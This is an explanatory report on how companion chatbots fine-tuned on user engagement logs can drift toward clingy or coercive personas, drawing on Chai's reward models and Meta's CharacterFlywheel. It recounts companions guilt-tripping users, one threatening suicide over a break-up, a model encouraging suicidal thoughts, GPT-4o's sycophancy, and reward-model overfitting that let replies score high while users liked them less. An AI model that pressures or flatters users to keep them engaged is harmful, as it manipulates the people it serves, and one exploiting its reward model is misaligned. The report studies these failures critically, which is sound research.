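# How persona drift arises when companion models are fine-tuned on user engagement logs

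## What is persona drift in a companion model?

A companion model is a language model deployed to maintain a personal relationship with a user or play a character, rather than to complete tasks. Its persona is the stable pattern of traits, tone and aims it shows in conversation. Persona drift is a change in that persona that neither the developer nor the user asked for. Much of it may be harmless, such as more frequent use of emojis. Researchers worry about drift towards a coercive persona, which pressures the user through guilt, possessiveness, threats, unwanted sexual advances or refusal to let them leave.

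Some companions are products in their own right, such as Replika and Character.AI. Others are general-purpose models like ChatGPT or Claude, and *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes how users turn these into companions by giving them a persona and a memory. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. Legislators also define companions by function. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, but excludes customer-service bots and video-game characters that can only talk about the game. New York's definition has three conditions, one of which is that the system retains information across sessions (Rijo, *Explaining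 companion chatbot*, 2026).

### How developers put a companion together

A companion model starts as a pretrained model, which developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. That text is full of people talking, so the model learns to continue in almost anyone's voice. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as playing different characters by predicting what each might say. Those characters presumably include the jealous husbands of fiction and internet forums.

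Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of data, so that one character becomes the default. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect conversations with good replies, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce those replies.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes the higher-scored replies more likely and the lower-scored ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training roughly this way, with scores from several sources that cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

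People can't rate millions of replies by hand, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to do much of the rating. It learns from examples of what people preferred or responded to, then scores each candidate reply in the context of the conversation. The chatbot will tend to produce more of whatever scores well. If the examples show that people reply to guilt trips, the reward model will give guilt trips high scores.

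All of this training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that then stay fixed while people chat. The rest of the companion is text that the model rereads each time it answers: a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, then a description of the character, then the conversation so far. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) built the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger from Meta's Llama 3.1 model. In *CharacterFlywheel*, they join exactly these three pieces into the input for their reward models.

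Character descriptions can be very long or nearly absent. Creators on Character.AI can write a definition of up to 32,000 characters. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) found that only 4% of the bots in its dataset had a definition, and only 33% had even the 500-character "long description". Most of the others had only a name, a short tagline and an opening line. When the description is shorter, more of the character has to come from the model's weights, so a change in the weights can affect the character more.

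Many companions also have a memory feature, which stores facts or summaries from past chats and inserts them into later ones. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps summaries of sessions, memories of particular episodes and a consolidated picture of the user. Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects and found that companions save the model's own conclusions about the user and the relationship more often than assistants do. The companion Miru saves impressions that the model has formed from the dialogue. The assistant GAIA excludes the model's claims from its evidence so that guesses are not later treated as facts about the user.

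### Three forms of drift

Researchers use "persona drift" for several related things. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), it means a gradual move away from the provider's specified personality during one interaction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it for divergence from whatever role the model was playing. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found companion users discussing "personality drift" both between model versions and within a supposedly stable version. This report uses the term for all of these, provided nobody asked for the change. The definition needs to be broad because a companion's persona can shift in three places, only one of which involves training.

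**Drift between versions** happens when the developer retrains the model and every user meets a somewhat different character. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, an assistant that many people treat as a companion. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began rolling back the update on April 28.

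Persona drift can happen within a single conversation, where the model's weights stay the same but its character changes as its context grows. Lu and colleagues measured how close the internal activity of three open models stayed to that of their default assistant characters. The models stayed close during coding and how-to questions but drifted in response to emotional disclosures and questions about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its default and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

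Drift in a companion model should be measured from the character that the developer or user specified. Distance from the assistant persona is not in itself drift, because a model that plays a pirate or a girlfriend is meant to leave that persona. But the specified character is harder to pin down than the assistant persona, especially when the specification is one line long.

**Drift carried by memory.** The weights stay fixed here too, but the memory feature carries the change into later conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) defines one form, memory-induced sycophancy, in which the model slants an answer that should be neutral towards the user's stored beliefs. In *OP-Bench* (2026), which told models to act as the user's friend, switching memory on made replies more deferential and agreeable across users with quite different backgrounds. That comparison rests on word clouds, so it is suggestive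 at best. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. None of this is coercion, but memory could also lead to more troubling behaviour. Miru records the user's responses to its unprompted messages as part of their relationship history, so a brush-off could affect how the companion behaves days later. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so whether this happens in practice is unknown.

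A user can partly tell these sources of drift apart. If starting a new chat restores the old persona, the drift came from the conversation. If the old persona returns only after the user clears the saved memory, the drift came from that memory. If the new persona appears even on a new account, the provider has changed something, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether it was the weights or the system prompt. OpenAI, for instance, edited GPT-4o's system prompt as an emergency fix the night before the full rollback.

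Only a change in the weights can come directly from training on users' chats. The other two forms might still contribute, since the logs also include conversations in which the model drifted, and these could become training data for the next version.

### Requested darkness, unrequested coercion and blandness

A companion can be possessive without malfunctioning, since people have long enjoyed fiction about such characters. Lee and Joseph found that relationship drama with male characters was among the most popular themes on Character.AI, with boyfriends and husbands who ranged from supportive to jealous to abusive. A character named "Alice the Bully" had drawn 259 million chats. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which generates test characters for safety evaluation, lists "possessive lover" among the common tropes of character platforms.

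Suppose a user picks a character described as "jealous vampire, cannot bear to be left" and writes that his knight will ride out at dawn. If the companion answers, "You will not pass that gate. You are mine," the model is correctly playing the character he chose.

Suppose a student has set up her companion as an easygoing study partner. One evening she mentions that she is going to dinner with friends, and it replies, "Again? I suppose they matter more than I do. Stay ten minutes. You owe me that." The words are milder than the vampire's, but this is the coercive persona, because nothing in the set-up called for it and the pressure falls on the student herself, not on a character she is playing. Users do report such behavior. One of the sixteen young adults whom Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion that threatened suicide at the suggestion of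 a break-up.

The border between the two is blurry in places. On Character.AI, the person chatting often didn't write the character and may have seen only the greeting. The vampire's owner might type, outside the story, that he really does have to go to work, and get the same treatment, which his consent to the fiction no longer covers. Another user might never ask for clinginess but reply faster and stay longer whenever the companion is clingy. She hasn't requested it in words, but she arguably has through her behaviour, which is mostly what a company has on record.

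After an update, though, companion users complain most loudly that the companion has gone flat. In an invented example, a woman tells her companion of two years that she got the job. A month ago it would have proposed a ridiculous toast. Now it writes, "Congratulations! That is a great achievement. Would you like some tips for your first day?" *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users called the successors "cold," "robotic," and "soulless." *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who had named the companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

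Blandness of this kind counts as drift if it came as a side effect of other training, though the change is in the opposite direction from coercion. It isn't drift if the developer made the model less warm on purpose, even if the user hated the change.

Complaints are also a poor way to find drift towards what users reward. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 platform changes that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions. Unless a change cut off access altogether, they included it only if it had set off a documented negative reaction. That criterion suits a study of distress, but it would exclude a companion that became a little more flattering or needy each month, to its users' satisfaction. The small number of users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o in OpenAI's trial before launch liked it.

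### From engagement logs to character

An engagement log stores conversations and users' reactions to them, including replies, ratings, requests to regenerate an answer, and return visits. The suspicion that training on such logs can produce a coercive companion is right only if four things are true.

1. Users reward certain replies, by answering them, rating them up or coming back.
2. The engagement log records those reactions.
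3. Training on the log makes replies of that kind more frequent.
4. The change spreads beyond those replies to the model's general character.

Each link in the causal chain needs its own evidence, because any of them could fail while the others hold. For example, for guilt trips to be rewarded, they would have to draw more of the measured user reaction than ordinary replies do. That depends on how people respond, so inspecting a model can't settle it.

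Engineers decide what the log records. One signal that Nie and colleagues tried at Meta is whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. By that definition, an irritated "stop it, I have to go" counts as much as a delighted answer.

Amplification depends on how heavily a company relies on these signals. OpenAI partly blamed thumbs ratings for its sycophantic update. Meta used predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up only to help choose fine-tuning examples, and based its main reward on the preferences of trained annotators. A finding about one pipeline therefore may not apply to another.

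The spread to general character is the least obvious step. A model could learn to plead when users say goodbye and otherwise stay the same, which would be a bad habit but hardly a new persona. Emergent misalignment suggests that a wider change is possible. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes this effect, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated contexts.

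Inferring the cause of a companion's behaviour from the behaviour itself is also unreliable. Companion apps sometimes respond to a goodbye with guilt or a refusal, but a possessive reply could come from romance fiction in the pretraining data or from a system prompt the company wrote. Knox and colleagues list engagement optimisation, training data that expresses possessiveness, and commercial incentives as possible causes, and present them all as hypotheses for others to test. No study appears to have followed a single deployed companion through all four links.

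## How does a chat log become a training signal?

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest early public account of how such a company can turn its users' chats into training data. At the time, developers usually built reward models by paying contractors to rank tens of thousands of replies. The Chai team thought this was slow and expensive, and doubted that contractors could tell which replies were engaging, so it judged replies by what users did next.

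### What Chai measured

The team defined four measures of how engaging a chatbot is:

- **Mean conversation length** is the average number of messages a user sends per session.
- **Retry rate** is the share of replies that users asked the app to regenerate at least once.
- **Star rating** is the share of rated replies that reached a chosen number of stars, out of four. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies.
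- **Day-30 retention** is the share of users who chat on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

Companies usually care most about retention, but each retention test takes a month, and the same users have to keep the same chatbot throughout. So Irvine and colleagues used conversation length as a quick test, usually over twelve hours, and ran the month-long test only on systems that beat the previous best.

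Conversation length is hard to average because a few enormous conversations can swing the mean. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, while about one in a thousand had more than 5,000. The team therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This makes statistical sense, but it excludes the longest conversations from the main measure, and those are where a clingy companion would have had the most time to influence the user.

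### From reactions to labels

To train a reward model, the team needed a label on every reply: 1 for engaging, 0 for not. They inferred these from user behaviour and called them pseudo-labels. Write yᵢ for the label on the i-th chatbot reply in a conversation that has L of them. The three rules were:

- **Continuation:** yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ L − K, and 0 otherwise. A reply counts as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it, so the last K replies get a 0. (The formula as printed in the paper gives one reply both labels. This version follows the paper's explanation.)
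- **Retry:** yᵢ = 1 if the user did not regenerate the reply, and 0 if the user did.
- **Stars:** yᵢ = 1 if the user gave the reply at least S stars, and 0 if fewer.

Each rule relies on a guess about why a user did something. A user who stops typing because her bus has arrived lowers the last reply's score just as a bored user does. Chai limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, and Irvine and colleagues found a spike in conversations that ended at that length. Unless they removed those cases, the continuation rule gave the companion's last reply before the limit a 0, regardless of its quality.

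Noise from outside interruptions, such as a user's bus arriving, does limited harm in a large dataset because the interruptions don't depend on what the companion wrote. Goodbyes are a more serious problem because the label depends on whether the companion accepts the goodbye or tries to keep the user talking.

### An illustration: two ways to say goodnight

This invented example uses the continuation rule with K = 1. A user writes, "I should sleep. Goodnight!" If the companion answers, "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow," and she closes the app, that reply gets a 0 because she sent no message after it. If the companion instead answers, "Please don't go. Five more minutes?" and she types, "I can't, I have work in the morning," the plea gets a 1 because she sent another message. The companion's reply to that message gets a 0 because she leaves without answering it.

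A user may much prefer a reply that lets her leave over one that keeps her talking. That preference makes no difference to a training signal based on whether the chat continues, because the chat ends when she leaves.

A larger K helps a little. With K = 2, the plea above also gets a 0, since she sent only one more message. Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 beat K = 1 and that raising K further did not help, although the published paper prints "X%" in place of the size of the gain. But if she had sent two messages arguing, the plea would still get a 1, while the kind goodnight gets a 0 under any K. The retry rule treats the goodnight more fairly, since few people would regenerate a pleasant one. However, Chai's most successful reward model required a reply to pass both rules, so the goodnight would still fail.

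The reward model will learn to favour pleading only if pleas lead users to send more messages. If users leave just as quickly after a plea as after a kind word, both will get the same low score.

### Choosing among replies

The reward models were versions of GPT-2, a small, old language model with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each one read the recent conversation and a candidate reply, and estimated the probability that the reply would earn a 1. The team trained them on data drawn from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, so a chat with ten replies appeared ten times. They also anonymised and published this dataset.

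In most of the later experiments, the reward model received only the last 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Doubling that limit brought no improvement. With so little context, it can score how well a reply suits the moment, but it can't penalize the reply for repeating something the user asked the companion to stop doing an hour earlier.

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on novels and other literature after finding that standard conversational data gave bland results. For each message, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest scorer (best-of-N selection with N = 4). Choosing from sixteen candidates lengthened conversations by about a further 14%, but it took four times as much computing, and every second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

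The abstract gives the best results as conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher. Both figures are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. If 10 of every 100 new users would have stayed for a month, about 13 did. The month-long test compared three versions of the reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
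|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. The retention figures have error margins of about 4.5 points, and its gap to the other two is too large to attribute to chance. Replies that prolong a conversation apparently differ from those that bring people back next month. This counts somewhat against the simplest version of the worry, that a company seeking retention must end up with a companion that won't let people leave. But the combined version had the best retention, and it still gives every final goodbye a 0.

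Star ratings were a weak signal. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. Reward models that predicted at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones.

Ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times the size added only 5. Based on these numbers, a company would lengthen conversations more by keeping more of its users' chats than by building a larger reward model.

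The experiments show that a model trained on user reactions can pick replies that keep people talking. The largest gap in the paper is that it contains no analysis of those replies, which may have been funnier, more flirtatious, more dramatic or more needy.

### From choosing replies to retraining the model

In these experiments, the reward model did not change the chatbot's weights. GPT-J produced the same range of replies as before, and the reward model discarded three out of four. If Chai had switched the reward model off, the chatbot would have immediately returned to its earlier behavior.

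Users could still meet a somewhat different character, because each chosen reply stays in the conversation and the model continues from it. Chai's researchers later saw something similar when they drew each reply in a chat at random from one of three models (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Blending Is All You Need*). They observed that each model picked up traits from what the others had written. Those three models also used rejection sampling with the 2023 reward model, and the team again judged success by retention and time spent.

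Irvine and colleagues left retraining to future work. They hoped to build a "data fly-wheel", in which they would use the latest conversations to fine-tune the reward model and then the chatbot. One reason to retrain the chatbot is that generating four replies and discarding three is wasteful. In a blog post about the same system, Chai Research promised a follow-up on using reinforcement learning to get the same performance from a single reply, which means training the reward model's preferences into the chatbot's weights.

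According to the blog post, the app was serving over 70 million replies a day, of which users regenerated about 20%, edited 3% and rated 1%. The company assembled a dataset of 170 million rows from the 14 million retries and 6 million conversation endings it logged each day. The company's "north star metric" was day-30 retention.

Chai has since described methods that do change the weights. In a June 2025 press release, Chai Research (2025) listed several, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. It said these methods steer its models with "real human preference signals" and improve day-30 retention. By November 2026, Chai advertised on its news page a tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning on top of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The same page links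 to a talk about developing Chai's models and "optimizing for user retention". On its research page, *Applied Research*, Chai writes that the only way to raise "metrics such as monetization and engagement" is to make the AI better.

So Chai appears to have moved from choosing replies to retraining on human preferences. Its public statements don't make clear which preferences it uses, or whether a user's next message still counts in a reply's favour.

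The fullest description of the whole loop comes from engineers who do not name their company. Their post, *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, sets out a repeating cycle:

1. Deploy a model and log its conversations.
2. Train reward models on the logs, including some that predict how many more turns a user will take or whether the user will return the next day or week.
3. Train the chatbot against those reward models, offline.
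4. Deploy the new version and start again.

The engineers also fine-tune directly on the replies that users pick when they swipe between alternatives, so the users do the rejection sampling. The post warns that user preference data is noisy and needs heavy filtering, and it describes rewards based on retention as experimental. It also suggests combining engagement rewards with safety constraints.

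Users' edits are another source of training data. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe how a developer can treat an edit as a text to imitate, as the preferred reply in a pair, or as a penalty to reduce. They had writing assistants and coding agents in mind, where an edit usually fixes a mistake. In role-play, users often edit a reply to write the character's next line themselves. Someone who rewrites a vampire's polite reply as a possessive one wants that change for his own story, but a model trained on the edit may become possessive in other people's chats. Chai's blog post treats an edit only as a sign that the original reply was bad, which avoids this particular problem.

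### An illustration: how a small preference compounds

Retraining matters because it can repeat. The following calculation shows how, with invented numbers.

Suppose 5% of a companion model's replies are clingy. For each message, the model generates two candidate replies, and a reward model picks one. When only one is clingy, the reward model picks it 60% of the time. The developer then trains the next version to copy the chosen replies exactly.

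If p is the share of clingy replies, both candidates are clingy with probability p², and exactly one is clingy with probability 2p(1 − p). The share among the winners is therefore

p′ = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p).

One round of selection raises the share from 5% to 5.95%, a difference that no user would notice. The share stays there if the developer only selects replies and never retrains, as in Chai's 2023 experiments. If each generation is trained on the replies selected from the last, the share reaches about 12% after five generations, 25% after ten and 47% after fifteen. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and no single update looks alarming compared with the one before.

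The result depends heavily on the 60% win rate. At 55%, the share of clingy replies reaches only 18% after fifteen generations, while at 70% it reaches 96%. If the reward model picks clingy replies half the time, their share stays at 5%, and if it picks them only 40% of the time, their share falls to about 0.2%. Users may also tire of clinginess as it becomes common, which would lower the win rate.

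Ordinary filtering can also interrupt the process. If the developer removes even one in five of the clingy replies from the winning set before training, the share of clingy replies shrinks instead of growing. But the filter has to recognise clinginess, and it may miss a sweetly worded guilt trip that doesn't appear to break any rule.

Other training data also dilutes the effect. If half of each generation's examples come from a fixed collection in which 5% of replies are clingy, the share of clingy replies levels off at about 6%, however many generations follow. When a developer switches base models, as Chai did from GPT-J to DeepSeek, the share resets to the new model's level unless the developer fine-tunes that model on the old logs.

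Developers also commonly add a penalty in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to where it started. According to the AI newsletter Turing Post, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses a measure called KL divergence to track how far the new model has moved from a reference model. Suppose that clingy replies score higher than others by an amount Δ, and that the penalty has strength β. The best trade-off between reward and penalty then multiplies the original odds of a clingy reply by e^(Δ/β), and longer training won't push the odds past that point. This limit holds only if the reference model stays the same. If each generation uses the previous one as its reference, the odds are multiplied again each time, and the compounding returns.

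The calculation covers only the spread of one habit, not any wider change in the model's character.

### Which companion makers train on chats?

In its July 2026 privacy policy, Chai Research (2026) states that it uses conversations, with personal identifiers removed, to "enhance and fine tune" the models behind its chatbots, and that one purpose is to provide "more engaging conversations". When the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the app in 2024, Chai's policy dated from March 2021, and the reviewers found nothing in it about training on chats. By then, Chai had already trained reward models on its users' conversations and published the data.

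Character.AI's policy, as updated in May 2026, allows the company to use information that users provide "to train our artificial intelligence/machine learning models", according to *AI Model Training Use of Chat and Voice Data*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in legal terms. According to DeleteMe, a privacy company, Character.AI tells users that it trains generative models on some of their data after taking steps to remove personal information, and that people in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom can opt out.

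How Character.AI uses the data is less clear. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries technology news, summarised a Character.AI blog post from August 2025. According to the summary, Character.AI tunes open models with feedback from its community, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and this increased engagement. The account is second-hand, and "feedback" could mean ratings, swipes or the length of a chat. Character.AI's investor a16z predicted great success for companies that build a "magical data feedback loop" by connecting user engagement back into the model.

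Replika's *Privacy Policy* is narrower. It allows the company to collect user feedback and "small portions" of messages, anonymise them immediately, and use them to train its safety algorithms and "enhance chatbot performance", which could cover fine-tuning the chatbot or something much more modest. Replika also uses outside companies' models to generate replies, and its contracts forbid those companies from training on the chats. It keeps the content of conversations out of its product analytics, where it measures retention. If it keeps the two strictly separate, it can't easily label a conversation by whether the user came back, though it could still use the feedback.

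An earlier version of the policy was even vaguer and did not specify whether Replika trained its models on personal chats, according to the Mozilla Foundation's review. The Center for Humane Technology's *Your Companion Chatbot is Feeding on Your Data* says that Character.AI and Replika both fine-tune their models on users' chats. Replika's current wording does not support a claim that strong.

People who use a general-purpose assistant as a companion are probably also contributing training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, analysed the privacy policies of six leading American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. But permission to train on chats covers many practices. A company could use the same conversations to teach a filter to recognise threats, to give its chatbot examples of good dialogue, or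 to reward the replies that kept people online, and only the last of these would reproduce the goodnight problem.

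## What changed when Meta trained its characters on user chats for fifteen versions?

Nie and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of how Meta used its users' chats to build fifteen successive versions of the model behind its characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They call the process CharacterFlywheel. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight more followed by March 2025. The stated goal was to raise engagement, so this is a good place to look for signs that such training makes characters clingy. The team reported several changes in style, including one that its reward model could not have rewarded directly, but published no measurements of clinginess.

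### One cycle of training

Suppose a user writes to a grumpy lighthouse keeper character on Instagram, "Rough day. Tell me about the storm again." The character answers, and Meta logs the conversation.

Filters first remove chats that raise privacy or safety problems. A program then groups similar messages and discards near-duplicates. Finally, the engineers adjust the mix so that at least 10% of the sample comes from the first turn of a conversation and no character supplies more than 3% of it.

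Next, trained annotators read the lighthouse keeper's description and the chat so far, then choose the more engaging of two possible replies. They also rewrite poor replies and flag two common faults: refusing a harmless request and falling back on stock phrases. In a separate task, annotators chat with characters and mildly provoke them to see whether they stay in character.

The team uses these comparisons to train its main reward model, which it calls the preference model. Let x be the system prompt, the character's description and the conversation so far. Let y₁ be the reply that the annotator chose and y₂ the one the annotator rejected. The model gives each reply a score r, and training minimises the loss

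L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into the probability that the annotator prefers y₁. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the gap. Comparing scores from different conversations therefore doesn't mean much.

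The team also trains smaller models on what users did, much as Chai did with its pseudo-labels, to predict whether a user will continue the chat, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback.

Meta then uses rejection sampling. For each selected chat, a model writes several replies and the reward model scores them. The best reply becomes a training example if its score passes a threshold. The ranking also uses predictions of whether the user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up. Some replies come from a larger, 405-billion-parameter model that Meta never deployed, so a character like the lighthouse keeper may learn from a reply that no user ever saw.

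The team fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on these examples, along with safety and general-purpose data, and applies a small round of DPO to fix urgent problems. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the preference model scores the chatbot's new replies to fixed conversation histories. Because the model scores one reply at a time, the training doesn't directly reward a strategy that takes several messages, such as turning cold to make the user try harder.

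The reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty, but the reference model is a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints, so the reference drifts too. But each version seems to start again from Llama 3.1. If so, habits pass from one version to the next mainly through the training data.

Finally, the team runs an A/B test. It typically gives the new model to a random 10% of users and the current one to another 10%, then compares the two groups' behaviour over a week.

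Nie and colleagues used annotators' judgements as the main reward because they could control the quality of those judgements, while user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. This weakens any claim that Meta simply trained its characters to do whatever kept people typing. However, the annotators were judging which reply was more engaging, and the team used A/B tests of real user behaviour to choose its training methods. For example, it adopted a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO after it beat the previous method by 1.5% on one engagement measure. User behaviour could therefore influence the model without entering the reward.

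### What Meta counted as engagement

The two main measures are engagement breadth and engagement depth. For a test with n users:

- **Breadth** = (1/n) × Σᵢ (days on which user i engaged ÷ days in the test)
- **Depth** = total engagement from all users ÷ number of users who engaged at all

Nie and colleagues do not say exactly what they add up to measure depth, but they mention a user's "total sends" in an appendix, so it is probably messages sent.

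In a hypothetical seven-day test with four users, one chats every day and sends 140 messages, one chats on a single day and sends 10, and two never open the app. Breadth is 8/28, or about 29%, and depth is 150/2, or 75 messages. If the daily user becomes absorbed and sends 280 messages, breadth stays at 29% while depth nearly doubles to 145.

A few heavy users can therefore raise depth greatly. Irvine and colleagues capped the conversations they counted at Chai, but Nie and colleagues don't describe a similar cap. Neither measure can distinguish users who are having fun from those who feel unable to leave, and a week is too short to find out whether people later regret the time they spent.

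### Did engagement rise?

The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch. The first two columns show changes relative to the model then in use. The others show how often the preference model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's, first on real users' conversations and then on conversations from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user chats | Win rate, internal chats |
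|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In Nie and colleagues' figures, six of the eight releases raised both breadth and depth, and in four of those both gains were statistically significant. They summarise the result as seven releases raising both, but one of the seven that raised depth, version 8, slightly lowered breadth.

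The total effect could still be large. If the team tested each version against the one before and every gain lasted, the eight results would compound to a rise of about 74% in depth and 21% in breadth. Both assumptions are generous, especially the second, because people often use a product more just after it changes.

Some of the increase came from pictures and had little to do with how the characters talked. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model and accounted for essentially all of that release's gain. In version 10, the model began to send pictures without being asked, which the team names as the main reason for that version's gain.

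### How version 12 went wrong

The preference model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user chats, but people who used version 12 sent less, with depth down 2.9%. On internal chats the win rate was only 43.7%, so by that measure the new version was worse.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to reward-model overfitting. A reward model's scores are reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. If reinforcement learning goes too far, the chatbot learns to produce unfamiliar replies that the reward model scores too highly, so its scores rise even as people like its replies less.

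Meta's reward model was inaccurate enough to make such errors. Before the team updated it with new comparisons, it predicted only 50–55% of annotators' choices in the next batch of live chats, barely better than chance. After the update, it predicted 67% of choices in the newest batch. The annotators also often disagreed with each other. When the team had three people judge each pair, reward models reached 71–73% accuracy on pairs where all three agreed, but only about 60% when the team picked one person's answer at random.

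The team concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and wrote that later versions stayed within this limit. But version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user chats and the largest rise in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, because only in version 12 did one rise sharply while the other fell well below 50%.

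A/B tests can catch some of the overfitting in companion models. They will expose an odd habit that the reward model overrates if it drives users away, but a clingy habit that keeps people typing would pass.

### The characters became more cheerful

The team used language models as judges to track the characters' tone. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% to 63.0%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from 26.9% to 18.6%.

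The timing suggests that public users' chats had little to do with either change. According to the appendix, preachiness fell between versions 3 and 6, all before the launch. Sentiment had already reached 55.6% by version 7, the last version before the launch, and was last measured in version 8, three weeks after the launch. Annotators and internal testers are therefore a likelier source of most of this shift.

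More cheerfulness is an improvement in a character who is supposed to be cheerful, but it would be drift in the grumpy lighthouse keeper. An average across characters can't distinguish the two, but Nie and colleagues also measured the share of replies that broke a character's instructions during mildly adversarial chats, which fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. So the characters followed their descriptions better as they became more cheerful, at least on the points those descriptions covered.

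The clearest sign of a shared persona is the model's overuse of "OMG" (in 4.1% of cases), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%), phrases that would not suit many characters. The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from the training data and cut their frequency in live chats by 60%.

### Why thumbs-up reward a flattering goodbye

In a small study, the models that predicted whether users would continue chatting or give a thumbs-up mostly agreed with the preference model about which chatbot versions were better. Nie and colleagues still decided against using user signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, citing the failure of version 12 and four biases.

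The most relevant bias is that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. Training on those reactions may teach a model to produce pleasantries and flattery, even if users were thanking it for something it said ten messages earlier. The team compares this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

Delayed feedback has a similar effect on questions. When a user asks for a story, the character may first ask "Funny or scary?" The user may leave that question unrated and then give the finished story a thumbs-up. The signal model learns to score long answers higher than the questions that made them good.

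The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies by activity. If romantic role-play draws a higher share of thumbs-up than image requests do, the signal model can score well by recognising romance, without judging the reply. This does no harm when every candidate reply belongs to the same romantic scene. But the model could favour a reply that turns an ordinary chat romantic, a possibility the team doesn't discuss.

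The fourth bias is that the signal models give too much weight to the user's earlier mood. Someone who has been delighted for twenty messages will probably like the next one too, so even a dull reply gets a high score.

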